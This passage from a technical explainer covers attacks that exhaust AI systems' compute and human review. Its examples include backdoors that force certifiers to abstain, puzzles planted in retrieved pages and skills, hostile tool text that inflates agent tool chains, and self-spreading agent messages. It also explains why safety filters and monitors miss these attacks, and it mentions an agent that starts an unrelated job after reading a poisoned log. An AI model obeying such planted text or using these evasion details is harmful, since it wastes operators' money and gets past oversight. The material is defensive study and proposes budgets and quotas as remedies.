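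Where failures are common, even the search is unnecessary. *GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026), which shares its first author with the survey of latency attacks, studied an image-recognition system in which a small model on a device passes uncertain images to a larger one in the cloud. Of 8,000 ordinary images, 46% went to the cloud. An attacker who knows which images these are can send only those, without changing a pixel. An attacker who doesn't know, but can try out eight random images for each one submitted, has a 99% chance of finding one that goes to the cloud.

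### Certifiers and the choice they force

Some systems abstain by design. A change too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier give a different label. A certifier is a program that tries to prove that no change up to a stated size could alter the label of a particular input. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2023) shows how an attacker can exploit what happens when the proof fails. An earlier version of the work, *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021), gives the details.

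For an input *x*, let *S*(*x*) be the set of all inputs close to it, for instance every image in which no pixel differs from *x* by more than a small amount ε. The certifier returns 1 if it can prove that the model gives every member of *S*(*x*) the same label as *x*, and 0 otherwise. After a 0, the system can't rule out tampering, so it abstains, meaning it withholds the prediction and starts the fallback.

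A certifier can return 0 for a stable prediction. Exact checks become impractical as networks grow, so most certifiers instead calculate a lower limit on the winning label's score across *S*(*x*) and an upper limit on each rival's score. If the winner's lower limit is above every rival's upper limit, the prediction is stable. The certifier never approves an unstable prediction, but because the limits are loose, it abstains on some stable ones.

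If the system abstains on a share *a* of its inputs, its total utility, for example its average accuracy, is

*u*_total = (1 − *a*) × *u*_model + *a* × *u*_fallback

The model runs on every input before the fallback can start, so the average cost is

*c*_total = *c*_model + *a* × *c*_fallback

A fallback that uses few resources, such as a simple rule, keeps the service running but reduces integrity, meaning how well the system does its job under attack. If the model is right 98% of the time and the rule 70%, accuracy is 97.7% when the model abstains on 1% of inputs and 72.8% when it abstains on 90%. Keeping answers accurate requires a fallback that needs more resources or takes longer, and the service becomes less available once that fallback reaches capacity. Refusing to act also reduces availability, as when a door stays locked because the system can't identify the person outside.

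The choice of fallback can affect the outcome more than the attack does. In their survey, Gu and colleagues cite driving simulations in which an attack that delayed a car's camera perception led to crashes in about 95% of cases. They point out that if the car's fallback were a safe stop, a comparable delay would reduce availability instead of causing a collision.

Suppose the model costs $0.002 per request and abstains on 1% of requests, which then go to human review at $2 each. The average cost per request is $0.002 + 0.01 × $2 = $0.022. Now suppose an attacker supplies 5% of the traffic and the model abstains on all of it, while the abstention rate on the other 95% stays at 1%.

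| | Ordinary traffic | 5% of traffic always abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests that go to review | 1% | 5.95% |
| Average cost per request | $0.022 | $0.121 |
| Reviews per 100,000 requests | 1,000 | 5,950 |
| Total cost per 100,000 requests | $2,200 | $12,100 |

Reviews grow about sixfold and the bill grows nearly as much, although 95% of the traffic hasn't changed. Each failing request costs $2.002, which is 91 times the ordinary average. If every request ended in abstention, there would be 100 times as many reviews. In general, the use of a fallback can grow by a factor of at most 1/*a*, where *a* is the share of requests that ordinarily reach it. An attack can therefore most overload a fallback that is rarely needed, which usually also has the least spare capacity.

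### How the certifier attack works

Lorenz and colleagues planted a backdoor that made models abstain when an image contained a hidden trigger, a white square of 4 × 4 pixels in the corner.

In the direct version, the attacker trains the model and supplies it to the victim. The training rewards correct, certifiable predictions on clean images, so the model passes the victim's tests. It also rewards overlapping score limits on images with the square, which makes the certifier's proof fail. In the indirect version, the victim trains the model, and the attacker only adds images with the square and random labels to the training data, in this case one for every hundred clean images. Since the square has no consistent label, the network can't learn a confident answer for it, and the scores are too close together for a proof.

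The table gives the share of predictions that the certifier could still approve after each attack. The first four rows are for handwritten digits with ε = 0.02, and the last is for German traffic signs with ε = 0.005. "Provable" training prepares a network specifically for certification.

| Attack and the training used | Clean images certified | Images with the trigger certified |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, attacker trains the model | 97.1% | 14.6% |
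| Indirect, ordinary training | 86.6% | 15.6% |
| Indirect, training on manipulated images | 91.5% | 15.7% |
| Indirect, provable training | 97.2% | 33.8% |
| Indirect, provable training, traffic signs | 82.2% | 40.8% |

On clean images, the backdoored models' results are close to those of models without a backdoor, so the victim would notice little. The largest drop, 95 percentage points, came from a direct attack that also taught the model to label triggered images correctly. In the final version, Lorenz and colleagues report that poisoning 1% of the data can make the model unavailable for up to 100% of triggered inputs.

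The indirect attack failed in one setting: with provable training at ε = 0.05, the certifier still approved 93.6% of triggered images. The researchers suspect that this training pushes the network towards a stable answer whatever the label. But networks with provable training labelled only 8.8% of triggered images correctly, averaged over the values of ε, so many certificates covered wrong answers.

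Lorenz and colleagues tried three existing defences against backdoors. Removing the least active 75% of units in one layer raised the certified share of triggered images from 15.6% to 38.0%, compared with 90.8% for clean images. The other two defences test whether a trigger pushes inputs towards one particular label, and they detected nothing because this backdoor doesn't favour any label.

Most of these experiments used small networks and small images. On a larger network, the certifier approved only 20% of clean traffic signs at ε = 0.005, so four out of five would have gone to the fallback even without an attack. Few operators are likely to run a certifier on live traffic at that rate. Still, the two expressions hold for any system with a step that can decline to answer. An attacker could also resubmit inputs that fail naturally, which requires no access to the training data, but the researchers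 measured only the backdoors.

### Networks that stop early and gates that pass work on

A multi-exit network can give an answer at several points. It checks its confidence at each one and stops once its confidence is high enough, so easy inputs use only the first few layers. DeepSloth, an attack described in the survey by Gu and colleagues, makes small changes to an image that keep the confidence low, so the network runs every layer.

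The DeepSloth attack also slowed a network that ran its first part on a device and the rest in the cloud. The attack made the network send 96% of inputs to the cloud on one set of images and 99.97% on another. Average delay rose to about 11 milliseconds on both sets, from 0.5 milliseconds on the first (a 22-fold slowdown) and 7.4 on the second (1.5-fold). On the second set, the network already sent many inputs to the cloud before the attack, so the attack added less delay.

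An attacker with full knowledge of the network also lowered its accuracy by 75–99%, which an operator would probably notice. Similar attacks slow early-exit language models, by up to a factor of five in one study of the BERT family. Retraining on altered text largely removed one of these slowdowns but lowered accuracy on ordinary text by 8 to 18 points.

In a cascade, the early exit leads to a different and larger model. The system in GateDrain compares the small model's probabilities for its two most likely labels, and sends the image to the cloud if the gap is below 0.72. The small model takes 1.3 milliseconds and the large one 27.4. Gu and colleagues changed images very slightly so as to narrow the gap, and the share that went to the cloud rose from 46.3% to 99.9%. They also tested attackers with less access:

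- Images prepared on a different small model raised the share to 69.4%.
- Random changes raised it to 88.5% when the attacker could see only whether each image went to the cloud, with at most 31 observations per image.
- One fixed pattern, added to every image, raised it to 78.75%.

An attacker might infer the route from the response time, since the two models differ so much in speed, but the researchers assumed this and did not test it over a real network. They also did not test whether the changes still work when captured by a camera.

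Cloud work per request roughly doubled, as the 1/*a* limit predicts for a system that already sends 46% of its images onward. Delay grew much more, because the simulated cloud model was near its capacity. With 50 requests a second, half of them from attackers, the slowest 1% of honest cloud requests took at least 1.7 seconds instead of 0.17. The increase ranged from 2.3-fold to 12.8-fold, depending on the pattern of arrivals. An operator with plenty of spare cloud capacity would mainly see its bill double.

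Longer chains give an attacker more paths to choose from. In AESOP, another attack in the survey by Gu and colleagues, each model's output determines which models run next. Steering inputs towards the most compute-intensive path increased computation 2,407-fold, compared with 117-fold for the best attack on a single model. When the researchers added batching, limited buffers and confidence thresholds, the operator could either accept a fall in throughput from 0.578 to 0.006 inputs a second or discard 96.7% of the data. An operator using an abstaining certifier faces the same choice between availability and integrity.

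Cleaning the input before it reaches the gate worked badly. Gu and colleagues tested twelve such filters, including image compression, blurring, added noise and random resizing. Against an attacker who ignored the filter, the best of them reduced the share sent to the cloud only to 85.6%. Attackers who took the filter into account raised it back to at least 99.8% for all twelve. The stronger filters also made ordinary images harder to recognise, which lowered the small model's accuracy by up to 6.1 percentage points and sent up to 7.5 points more of the ordinary traffic to the cloud.

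Those results concern image classifiers, and the researchers don't claim that every adaptive system is vulnerable. A text service that passes uncertain questions from a small language model to a large one has the same structure. Its operator can at least calculate the worst case without running an attack, by working out what a day would cost if every question went to the large model.

### Safety filters and human reviewers

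Safety filters, which check requests or replies for harmful content, are often language models, so an attacker can make them do needless work. The survey by Gu and colleagues describes an attack that made such filters reason at length, using 13 to 63 times the usual tokens and causing up to 148 times the usual delay. A single planted document could deprive other AI agents of capacity on a filter they shared.

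False alarms can do harm without using more computation. In another attack from the survey, short, plausible safety warnings spoken into a robot's audio channel made it stop in up to 98.3% of attempts. The survey classifies this as denial of action rather than a latency attack, because the robot does no extra work. The robot behaves as its designers intended, since stopping is the safe response to a real warning.

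For a text service, a false alarm on the attacker's own request adds little work if the filter just refuses the request. It adds more if it triggers another step, such as a second, larger model or a human review. If the filter flags 0.5% of ordinary messages, an attacker who sends only messages that trigger it can cause up to 200 times as much follow-up work as the same number of ordinary messages would. Making the filter less sensitive would reduce that work but let more harmful content through. Filters can also block honest users if the attacker's text gets into their requests, for instance through a web page that an agent reads.

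Human review is the hardest fallback to expand. Lorenz and colleagues note that a model makes a prediction in a few milliseconds while a person needs at least seconds, about a thousand times longer, and that the difference in hourly cost makes the gap in expense even larger. Cloud capacity can grow within minutes, but new reviewers must be hired and trained.

Suppose the service in the cost example receives 100,000 requests a day and has staff for 1,500 reviews, 50% more than it normally needs. Under the 5% attack, 5,950 cases arrive each day and the backlog grows by 4,450. Reviewers who take cases in order of arrival spend five-sixths of their time on the attacker's cases. After a week, 31,150 cases are waiting. If the attack then stops, the staff can reduce the backlog by 500 cases a day and need about two months to clear it.

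An attacker can have other people send the cases unknowingly. Lorenz and colleagues give the example of an app store that scans each new app automatically and passes doubtful ones to human reviewers. An attacker who has planted a backdoor in the scanner could hide the trigger in a code library that many developers use. Honest developers would then submit apps that fail the scan, and the reviewers would be overwhelmed. Blocking those developers would further the attack by denying service to genuine customers.

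A long queue may also make reviews less reliable. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, most of whom work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, argue in *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (2025) that human oversight of AI creates a new attack surface. They list fatigue among the conditions that can stop overseers from doing their job. A tired reviewer may approve a case that a rested one would have stopped, so an attacker could overload reviewers first and then try to get such a case approved.

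### Remedies and what they cost

A limit protects a fallback only if it applies before the fallback starts. The survey by Gu and colleagues distinguishes caps on the work entering an expensive stage from caps on the results leaving it. A cap on results protects later stages, but usually not the stage itself. For example, capping published review decisions at 1,500 a day saves reviewers no time. The limit should also count fallbacks rather than requests, because a request quota counts a $0.002 answer the same as a $2 review.

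GateDrain directly tested four of the available remedies, namely quotas, reserved capacity, priority queues and refusals that take little computation. Gu and colleagues simulated the cloud queue using processing times they had measured on a real graphics processor. Of the 50 clients, 25 were attackers, 12 were honest and signed in, and 13 were honest and anonymous. Each client could send up to five images to the cloud at once, and after that 0.69 a second, about one and a half times the ordinary rate.

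The quota worked well when each attacker used one identity. For signed-in users, the time within which 99% of cloud answers arrived fell from 1,736 to 252 milliseconds. The quota failed when the attackers split the same load among 250 identities, each of which stayed below the limit. The table shows how the policies performed in that harder case.

| Policy | Delay for signed-in users (ms) | Delay for all honest users (ms) | Anonymous honest requests refused cloud service |
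|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1,738 | 1,738 | 0.8% |
| Quota per identity | 1,730 | 1,729 | 1.8% |
| Half the queue reserved for signed-in users | 886 | 878 | 1.9% |
| Signed-in users served first | 77 | 5,262 | 0.8% |
| Quota, reserved space and priority together | 77 | 1,600 | 2.8% |
| The same, plus a cap on all anonymous requests | 72 | 85 | 52.1% |

Separate queues protect signed-in users but delay anonymous ones, who wait longer than they would with no defence if priority is the only measure. The overall cap shortens the delay for everyone who still gets through, but it refuses half of the honest anonymous requests. That refusal rate follows mostly from the traffic volumes. Attackers send 25 requests a second to the cloud and honest anonymous users send about 6, while the cap admits about 15 of the 31. Nothing distinguishes one sender from another, so each group loses about half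 of its requests.

Attackers who varied their timing and number of identities couldn't raise the delay for signed-in users above 90 milliseconds. But attackers in the simulation can't sign in. On a service where anyone can open an account with an email address, users would need a stronger qualification for this protection than being signed in, such as a payment history.

Quotas on human review are easier to set because honest users rarely need a review. In the cost example, a person who makes 20 requests a day needs one about every five days. A quota of one review a day would limit each attacking account to $2 of reviews instead of $40. About 1.7% of such honest users would exceed it on any given day if failures were spread evenly. In practice they aren't, and people with unusual documents, accents or names may fail repeatedly, so a quota would affect them most.

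A refused request still needs some response, and in GateDrain it was the small model's answer, which the device had already computed. Gu and colleagues estimate that, with all the measures in place, this lowers accuracy for honest users from 89.7% to 85.5%. Returning the unchecked answer is reasonable for photo labels but dangerous where the skipped step is a security check, because an attacker could fill the review queue and then submit the app or payment that a reviewer would have stopped. In such cases the service has to refuse outright, for example with a fixed message that the case must wait.

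Lorenz and colleagues conclude that a fallback must be able to handle the system's full load. That may be affordable if the fallback is a larger model. For the human reviewers in the example, it would mean 100,000 reviews a day at a cost of $200,000, so the operator has to decide in advance which cases to delay and which to refuse.

The argument for remembering past failures is based on a calculation, not on experiments. The service stores a fingerprint of each failing request with the fallback's decision, and reuses that decision when the same request returns. If this caught every copy and variant, each failing request would reach the fallback only once. The attacker would have to find a new failing request each time, which takes about 100 attempts in the example, and would then use the fallback no more often than anyone else.

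However, exact matching misses altered copies, and looser matching can give an honest user a decision made for someone else's case. A reviewer's mistake would also repeat until somebody corrected the record, and sharing stored answers between accounts could reveal private information. Storing answers would help little where failures are as common as in GateDrain, because an attacker can always find a new image that goes to the cloud.

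Limits on retries are just as untested, but their effects are easier to estimate. If a service retries up to three times when a reply fails a format check, a request that always fails uses four model calls. If the customer's software also retries three times, the total rises to 16. Suppose that a legitimate request fails 5% of the time, randomly and independently on each attempt. One retry leaves 0.25% of requests unanswered, and two more bring this close to zero. Cutting the service's retries from three to one therefore halves the maximum number of model calls per request, but about one legitimate request in 400 fails. Retries help only with failures that might not recur, such as a timeout. When the input itself causes the failure, another attempt will probably fail too, so the software should stop after the first.

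## Limiting what agents spend on content written by others

An attacker can run up a service's costs without contacting it, by planting text where the service will read it. Assistants answer questions by fetching web pages, searching company documents and calling other people's software, and the model receives the resulting text alongside the user's request. The model may then follow instructions in that text when it should treat the text only as information, a weakness known as indirect prompt injection. Quotas meant for abusive accounts help little, because genuine customers send the requests that trigger the extra work.

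### Decoy problems in retrieved text

In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) planted puzzles in the pages that reasoning models consulted. The puzzles were unrelated to the user's question, but the wording around them gave the model a reason to solve them. The model did so in its reasoning tokens, which users rarely see, and then answered the question.

Puzzles with many small steps that a model can check triggered the most reasoning. Three models averaged about 21,000 reasoning tokens on a Sudoku and about 8,900 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, although most people would find the Olympiad problems far harder. The researchers suspect that a model goes back and tries again mainly when it can tell that a step was wrong.

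The largest increase was 46-fold, for OpenAI's o1 on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. On FreshQA, where the model received long Wikipedia articles, the increase was 13-fold. The table also shows the cost of each request at the prices assumed earlier, $1 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

| Questions put to o1 | Reasoning tokens, clean page | Reasoning tokens, planted page | Multiple | Cost, clean page | Cost, planted page | Multiple |
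|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 570 | 7,150 | 13 | $0.014 | $0.080 | 5.8 |
| SQuAD | 160 | 7,440 | 46 | $0.002 | $0.075 | 37 |

The puzzle added about 7 cents in both cases, and the multiples differ mostly because the ordinary SQuAD answer was so cheap. If assistants read such a page 10,000 times a day, the puzzle would cost their operators about $700 a day, while the attacker would pay nothing after planting it.

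Across nine models, reasoning tokens increased 13-fold to 46-fold on SQuAD and 3-fold to 13-fold on FreshQA. The smallest increase was for DeepSeek-R1 on stories that require several steps of deduction, where reasoning at most doubled. Answers mostly stayed correct. o1 answered 91% of the FreshQA questions correctly with clean pages and 95% with planted ones. Claude 3.7's accuracy on murder mysteries fell from 80% to 66%, a difference of only seven questions out of 50. Newer models were not more resistant. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, averaged 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7.

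The researchers also planted puzzles in the files that coding agents read. The most effective place was a skill, an installable file of instructions for a particular kind of task. Reasoning tokens rose 2.8-fold in Claude Code, 4.3-fold in Codex and 12.7-fold in OpenCode, and the finished programs passed all their tests. Other planted files raised Claude Code's reasoning tokens by only 10% to 40%, an effect Kumar and colleagues call negligible, but its output tokens more than doubled. The researchers note that the agents wrote extra files to solve the puzzle, so an operator who tracks only reasoning tokens would miss much of the increase.

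Attackers can use contradictions as well as puzzles. *CODE* (2026) describes an attack that makes a reasoning model deliberate for longer by planting conflicting material in a searchable document collection.

### Snippets that lengthen generated code

Before completing a function, coding assistants often search a collection of existing code for similar passages and add them to the prompt. In *DRAINCODE*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) poisoned such a collection with short comments, chosen using the model's weights to make the end-of-sequence token less likely while keeping the rest of the output close to normal. In their examples, the model wrote the requested function correctly and then continued with unnecessary code.

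Their summary reports outputs 3 to 10 times as long, 85% more delay and 49% more energy. The delay and energy figures come from one model, CodeQwen-7B, on RepoEval, a benchmark of functions from real repositories. The 49% is the smallest energy increase in the main experiment, and DeepSeek-Coder's energy use on the same benchmark rose 155%. On Odex, a set of short programming problems, outputs were 11 to 23 times as long because ordinary answers had fewer than 100 tokens.

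DeepSeek-Coder's code worked almost as often with the attack as without it, passing the tests on 31.9% of the RepoEval tasks compared with 33.1%.

DrainCode still works on a single reply, so a hard cap on reply length limits the damage. The table shows how DeepSeek-Coder behaved under four caps.

| Condition | RepoEval: average tokens | RepoEval: energy (joules) | Odex: average tokens | Odex: energy (joules) |
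|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, cap of 1,024 | 314 | 3,350 | 83 | 734 |
| Attack, cap of 256 | 251 | 3,385 | 255 | 3,883 |
| Attack, cap of 512 | 488 | 4,036 | 511 | 3,997 |
| Attack, cap of 1,024 | 1,024 | 8,532 | 890 | 8,086 |
| Attack, cap of 2,048 | 1,846 | 14,849 | 2,038 | 14,411 |

With output capped at 256 tokens, the attack on RepoEval used about as much energy as ordinary work. But the average answer there without an attack has 314 tokens, so that cap would cut off many useful functions. On Odex, the attack still used five times as much energy as ordinary work under the same cap. Operators should therefore set the cap by task.

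The attacker doesn't need to know which model the victim runs. Comments prepared on one model made the other three models' RepoEval output 1.3 to 2 times as long. All four models had only seven or eight billion parameters, and the attack requires the victim to download a poisoned collection.

### Why a cap on each reply does not cap a task

An agent writes a new reply at each step of a task. If the software allows *n* replies of at most *M* tokens each, the agent can write *nM* tokens. Its input can grow faster still, because most agents send the whole record of the task back to the model at every step. If the record starts at *c* tokens and each step adds *a*, the model reads in total

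total input = *n* × *c* + *a* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

Suppose the record starts at 5,000 tokens and each step adds 500 tokens of model output and 500 of tool results. The table uses the same prices as before.

| Steps | Output tokens | Input tokens | Cost | Cost as a multiple of the 10-step task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,000 | 95,000 | $0.15 | 1 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 290,000 | $0.39 | 2.7 |
| 40 | 20,000 | 980,000 | $1.18 | 8 |
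| 80 | 40,000 | 3,560,000 | $3.96 | 27 |

Every reply here is 500 tokens, so a cap of 2,000 tokens per reply would never take effect. Many providers charge less for text the model has recently processed, which reduces these bills, but the input still grows in the same way.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) showed in *Beyond Max Tokens* how a tool provider can exploit this. They studied tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets agents find and use other people's software. The attacker runs a tool that the agent has good reason to call. The researchers changed only the text that the tool shows the agent, and this forced the agent to make several calls, each with a long, pointless input, before it received the genuine result.

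The attack was tested on six models and 464 queries. On one of the two benchmarks, Mistral Large wrote an average of 87 tokens per query with the honest tool and 57,255 with the hostile one, 658 times as many. The smallest increase in the study was about 66-fold. Depending on the model and benchmark, the attack lengthened the chain of tool calls and still left a correct answer on 76% to 96% of queries, compared with a success rate of 84% to 100% with honest tools. An unrelated workload on the same machine ran at about half its normal speed during the attack.

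Fixed text that the researchers wrote by hand produced much of the added length without a sophisticated search. It drew 33,000 to 71,000 tokens per query, compared with 57,000 to 90,000 for the optimised version. Optimisation made a bigger difference to the success rate, which was as low as 50% for the handwritten text.

Those results come from a simulator with one tool and simple tasks. In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) put a similar trick into a skill for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and measured real usage. Input tokens rose 2.7- to 16.4-fold, far less than the 66- to 658-fold rise in output in the simulator. One reason is that an ordinary OpenClaw request already contains 13,000 to 61,000 tokens, since the assistant's instructions and list of skills are sent with every call. Another is that the agents had general-purpose tools and often wrote a short script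 to produce the long input instead of writing it out themselves.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest increase, with its estimated cost per request rising from 1.9 cents to 28.6 cents, although it wrote only 1,273 tokens of output. The provider had cached about 91% of the input text both with and without the attack, so a discount on cached text would lower the bill but not the 16-fold increase in input. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed at the most demanding setting after using about $1.01 of tokens, compared with 19 cents for an ordinary request. A user would have noticed the missing result only after the money was spent.

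### Messages that spread and work that hides

Some systems divide a task among several agents that message each other. In *CORBA*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) gave one agent a message that kept it repeating itself and passing the message on, so that each neighbour did the same. They tested this attack on two open-source frameworks, AutoGen and Camel, with four commercial models.

The share of agents that the message blocked depended on the model and on which agents could write to each other. When ten agents shared one conversation, it blocked 30% to 92% of them. Among arrangements that restricted contact, the most exposed was a star, in which agents communicate through a central one, with 92% to 98% blocked. In a separate test with six agents in free conversation, nearly all were blocked within 20 turns. The models are now old, and the researchers measured how many agents stopped working,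 not how much money the system spent.

LeechHijack differs from the other attacks because the extra work is useful to the attacker. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a tool that works as advertised but also returns an unrelated problem, which the agent solves as if it were part of the task. The attacker receives the answer, and the user still gets a correct result. The attack succeeded in 77% of attempts on average and increased resource use by 18.6%.

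Such an attack needs no stolen password or key. *Beyond Direct Access* (2026) points out that an agent may refuse to reveal an access key but still use it to complete an outsider's request.

### Why checks on the answer miss these attacks

A reviewer who compares answers before and after an OverThink attack will usually find nothing wrong, because the user still gets the right answer. A reviewer will also usually find nothing wrong with code that passes its tests. Gu and colleagues note that a monitor may also need signals such as timing, repetition or truncation.

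Safety filters can miss these attacks because they look for dangerous content or attempts to override instructions, and a list of numbers or a puzzle contains neither. In the tool-chain study by Zhou and colleagues, two safety models read the full record of each task, and the agent's own model also checked itself. Each flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks. The monitor in the CORBA experiments caught fewer than a quarter. Human readers did little better with DrainCode, as three experienced programmers rated the attacked RepoEval code 4.19 out of 5 for readability and the ordinary code 4.20.

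Evidence is mixed on whether filters catch OverThink attacks. Kumar and colleagues found that three commercial and open-source filters, including Llama Guard, flagged none of their planted puzzles. Zhou and colleagues report that Llama Guard 3 often flagged OverThink-style puzzles, but they had placed the puzzle in the user's question and given the filter the whole record of the task. Filters may therefore catch more when they check the model's working as well as the incoming page.

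Cleaning retrieved text can prevent extra reasoning, but it makes answers less accurate. Kumar and colleagues tested this on pages where they had planted puzzles related to the page's subject. Using a second model to remove irrelevant passages eliminated the extra reasoning but lowered accuracy from 60% to 30%, because useful facts were removed too. Paraphrasing the page lowered accuracy to 40% and still left reasoning 50% above normal. Paraphrasing worked better against generic puzzles, eliminating the extra reasoning with accuracy at 50%. An operator who can't rely on detecting planted text has to limit how much computation it can trigger.

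### A budget for each task

A task budget is a hard cap on everything one user request can cause, including every model call, retry and tool charge. The software that runs the agent has to enforce it, because planted text can influence what the agent decides to do. Account permissions don't provide this protection. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026), a study of agents on supercomputers, describes an agent that reads a poisoned log while diagnosing a failed job and then starts an unrelated one. The user's account allows both actions, so the system may record nothing unusual.

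Zhou and colleagues tested caps on tokens per session and on tool calls. The caps limited the worst-case cost, but the attack still succeeded on most models because it used up whatever the caps allowed. A task budget therefore limits the loss but doesn't reveal that an attack took place.

The right budget depends on how much honest tasks differ in cost. In the step example, a budget of $4 allows an 80-step task to finish but lets an attack on a 10-step task cost 27 times the usual amount. A budget of 50 cents limits the attack to about three times the usual amount, but it also stops the honest 80-step task after 23 steps, when the user has paid 48 cents for unfinished work. Tight budgets do the most damage to research, large programming jobs and other long tasks, which are often the reason for using an agent.

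Pausing an agent at its spending limit is usually better than stopping it. The software can save the work, tell the user what the agent has spent and ask whether to continue. Someone who ordered a large programming job will probably agree, while someone who asked for tomorrow's weather will not. Asking doesn't work for agents that run overnight, so their owners need to approve a larger budget in advance. That budget should be based on the user's request, not on anything the agent reads later. Kumar and colleagues suggest setting the amount of reasoning the same way, because a planted page could otherwise cause the system to choose a higher setting, but they did not test this.

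Each tool call needs a time limit and a limit on computing power, in addition to the agent's token budget. *MalTool* (2026) lists hostile tools that sleep, retry endlessly or occupy the processors while the agent waits, and a token budget would not catch any of these. The software should also shut down whatever the agent started once the task ends, since Zhang's survey reports that agents which operate a computer can leave background processes running with no clear end.

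### Limits on steps and delegation

A step limit is easy to enforce but doesn't restrict what happens in each step. Zhou and colleagues let agents write up to 16,384 tokens per reply and gave a comparison attack six tool calls to match their own attack. Six replies of that length come to 98,304 tokens, so a limit of ten steps would not have prevented the 658-fold increase. Limiting how much an agent can send to a tool would have helped more in that experiment. A weather service doesn't need 10,000 tokens of input, but a tool that saves program files might, so the limit has to vary by tool.

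In the OpenClaw experiments, the attacks added only six to nine model calls. A step limit tight enough to block them would also stop legitimate tasks that take a few more steps than usual. Step limits are more useful against agents that never finish.

Delegation needs a separate limit because it multiplies budgets. If each agent may start three helpers and delegation can go four levels deep, one request can produce 121 agents (1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81). With $1 each, they could spend $121. If they all share the first agent's $1, the total cannot exceed $1, however many helpers there are. Limiting delegation to two levels reduces the number of agents to 13.

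A shared budget would also limit the cost of a CORBA-style message, but the message could still use up the money that other agents need for honest work. Reserving part of the budget for each agent would reduce this problem but leave some money unused. The CORBA paper tested no limits of this kind. A low limit on delegation depth would also slow down jobs that honest users split among many agents, such as reviewing hundreds of files.

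### Comparing costs and vetting tools

Budgets have to leave room for long tasks, so an attack on a short task can use many times the normal amount of computation and stay within the limit. Comparing each task with similar ones can reveal such attacks. Zhou and colleagues recommend these comparisons for telling legitimate tool use from deliberately wasteful chains of tool calls, but they did not test them. The published 66-fold increase in output would probably be easy to detect this way. The twofold and threefold increases would be harder to detect, because an agent's usage can vary that much for innocent reasons.

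LeechHijack's 18.6% increase in task cost is too small to see in any single task. The researchers call the attack practically undetectable by existing code audits and runtime monitors, but an operator with enough traffic could still find it by averaging costs over many tasks. If the standard deviation of task costs is as large as their mean, an 18.6% rise is three standard errors above a known baseline after about 260 tasks, provided they all involve the suspect tool and otherwise resemble the baseline. Comparing costs by tool, document and website also reveals a planted page that adds 7 cents to each of thousands of tasks without ever exceeding a budget.

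Legitimate tasks can also be expensive, and a new kind of task has no past costs to compare against. An unusual cost should therefore lead to a pause or a review, not an automatic block. Reviews take staff time, so operators will want to start with the tools and sources that add the most to the total bill.

Vetting reduces the number of malicious tools that reach an agent. OpenClaw users can install a public skill with a single command, and the text of every enabled skill goes into every model call, whether or not the agent uses it. Removing unused skills therefore saves money even when all of them are harmless. *A2M* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can tune a tool's description so that agents choose it more often, which is a reason to give agents a fixed list of approved tools instead of a whole marketplace.

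Reading a tool's code can miss the attack, because these tools often do what they advertise and the text they return causes the harm. A better test runs the same tasks with and without the tool, on an isolated system with a small budget, and compares tokens, calls and time. This would catch the chains in *Beyond Max Tokens* if they appeared during the test. It could miss LeechHijack, which stays inactive until a trigger occurs, so the operator also has to monitor costs after approval and repeat the test when the tool changes.

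Collections of code and documents need similar care. The best of three detectors tested in the DrainCode paper found 68% of the poisoned RepoEval snippets, but its overall accuracy was only 62%, so it would also reject much harmless code. Checking who supplied a collection is probably more reliable than using a detector, though it excludes useful material from unknown authors. Limiting an agent to approved tools and sources also makes it less able to handle the long, open-ended tasks that users want many agents for.

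## Keeping one user's load from delaying everyone else

A budget limits how much computation one request can use, but other users may still have to wait while that request runs. Many requests share each graphics processor, so whether an attack causes an outage depends on how the server divides the processor's time and memory among them.

### When an expensive request becomes an outage

In their survey, Gu and colleagues model a service as a series of stages that run one after another. If an attack makes one stage *A* times slower, and that stage normally takes a share *f* of the total time, the whole request takes

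1 + *f* × (*A* − 1)

times as long as usual. If the request normally takes time *T* and has a deadline *D*, it arrives late only if

*A* > 1 + (*D*/*T* − 1) / *f*

Suppose a support chatbot takes 4 seconds to respond, 2 of them to write the answer, and visitors give up after 10 seconds. Writing would have to take more than four times as long before anyone gave up, so if replies are capped at three times the ordinary length, no prompt can drive visitors away through length alone. In one attack from the survey, the object-tracking stage of a car's camera system ran 454 times slower on average, but the whole system ran only 28 times slower.

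A cap or timeout turns a long delay into a shortened answer or a refusal. That harms the sender but frees the processor for other people.

The formula covers only the request under attack, and an attacker usually doesn't care when that answer arrives. Other users' requests are delayed if they go through the same overloaded stage, and the delays last longer if work accumulates. In the camera system, false objects stayed on the tracker's list, which grew from about 20 entries to about 1,700. Unfinished replies similarly accumulate in a language-model server's memory.

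The outcome also depends on how the service handles requests when it can't keep up. A customer's software can try another provider after a quick refusal, but if the request times out in a queue, the software may send it again and add to the load. Gu and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how long ordinary users wait, how many useful answers the service completes, and how long it takes to recover after the attack.

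### How requests share a graphics processor

A language model uses all the text so far to choose each new token. To avoid processing that text again at every step, the server keeps the model's working results for each earlier token in the graphics processor's memory. This store is the KV cache, named after the two sets of numbers it holds, keys and values. The memory it needs per token is

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

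where a head is one of several units in a layer that look up earlier text in parallel. With 32 layers, 8 heads, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number, which is typical of small open models, each token takes 131,072 bytes. A 10,000-token conversation then needs about 1.3 gigabytes. The server normally frees this memory only when the reply ends.

Servers process many requests together as a batch, because this uses the processor far more efficiently than taking them one by one. Older systems kept each batch together until its longest reply was complete. Most current ones use continuous batching, in which requests can join or leave at every step:

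1. The server admits the next waiting request if it has a free place in the batch and enough memory for the prompt.
2. The model reads the prompt, fills the request's KV cache and writes the first token. Many servers split long prompts into pieces of, say, 512 tokens, so that other replies can continue between pieces.
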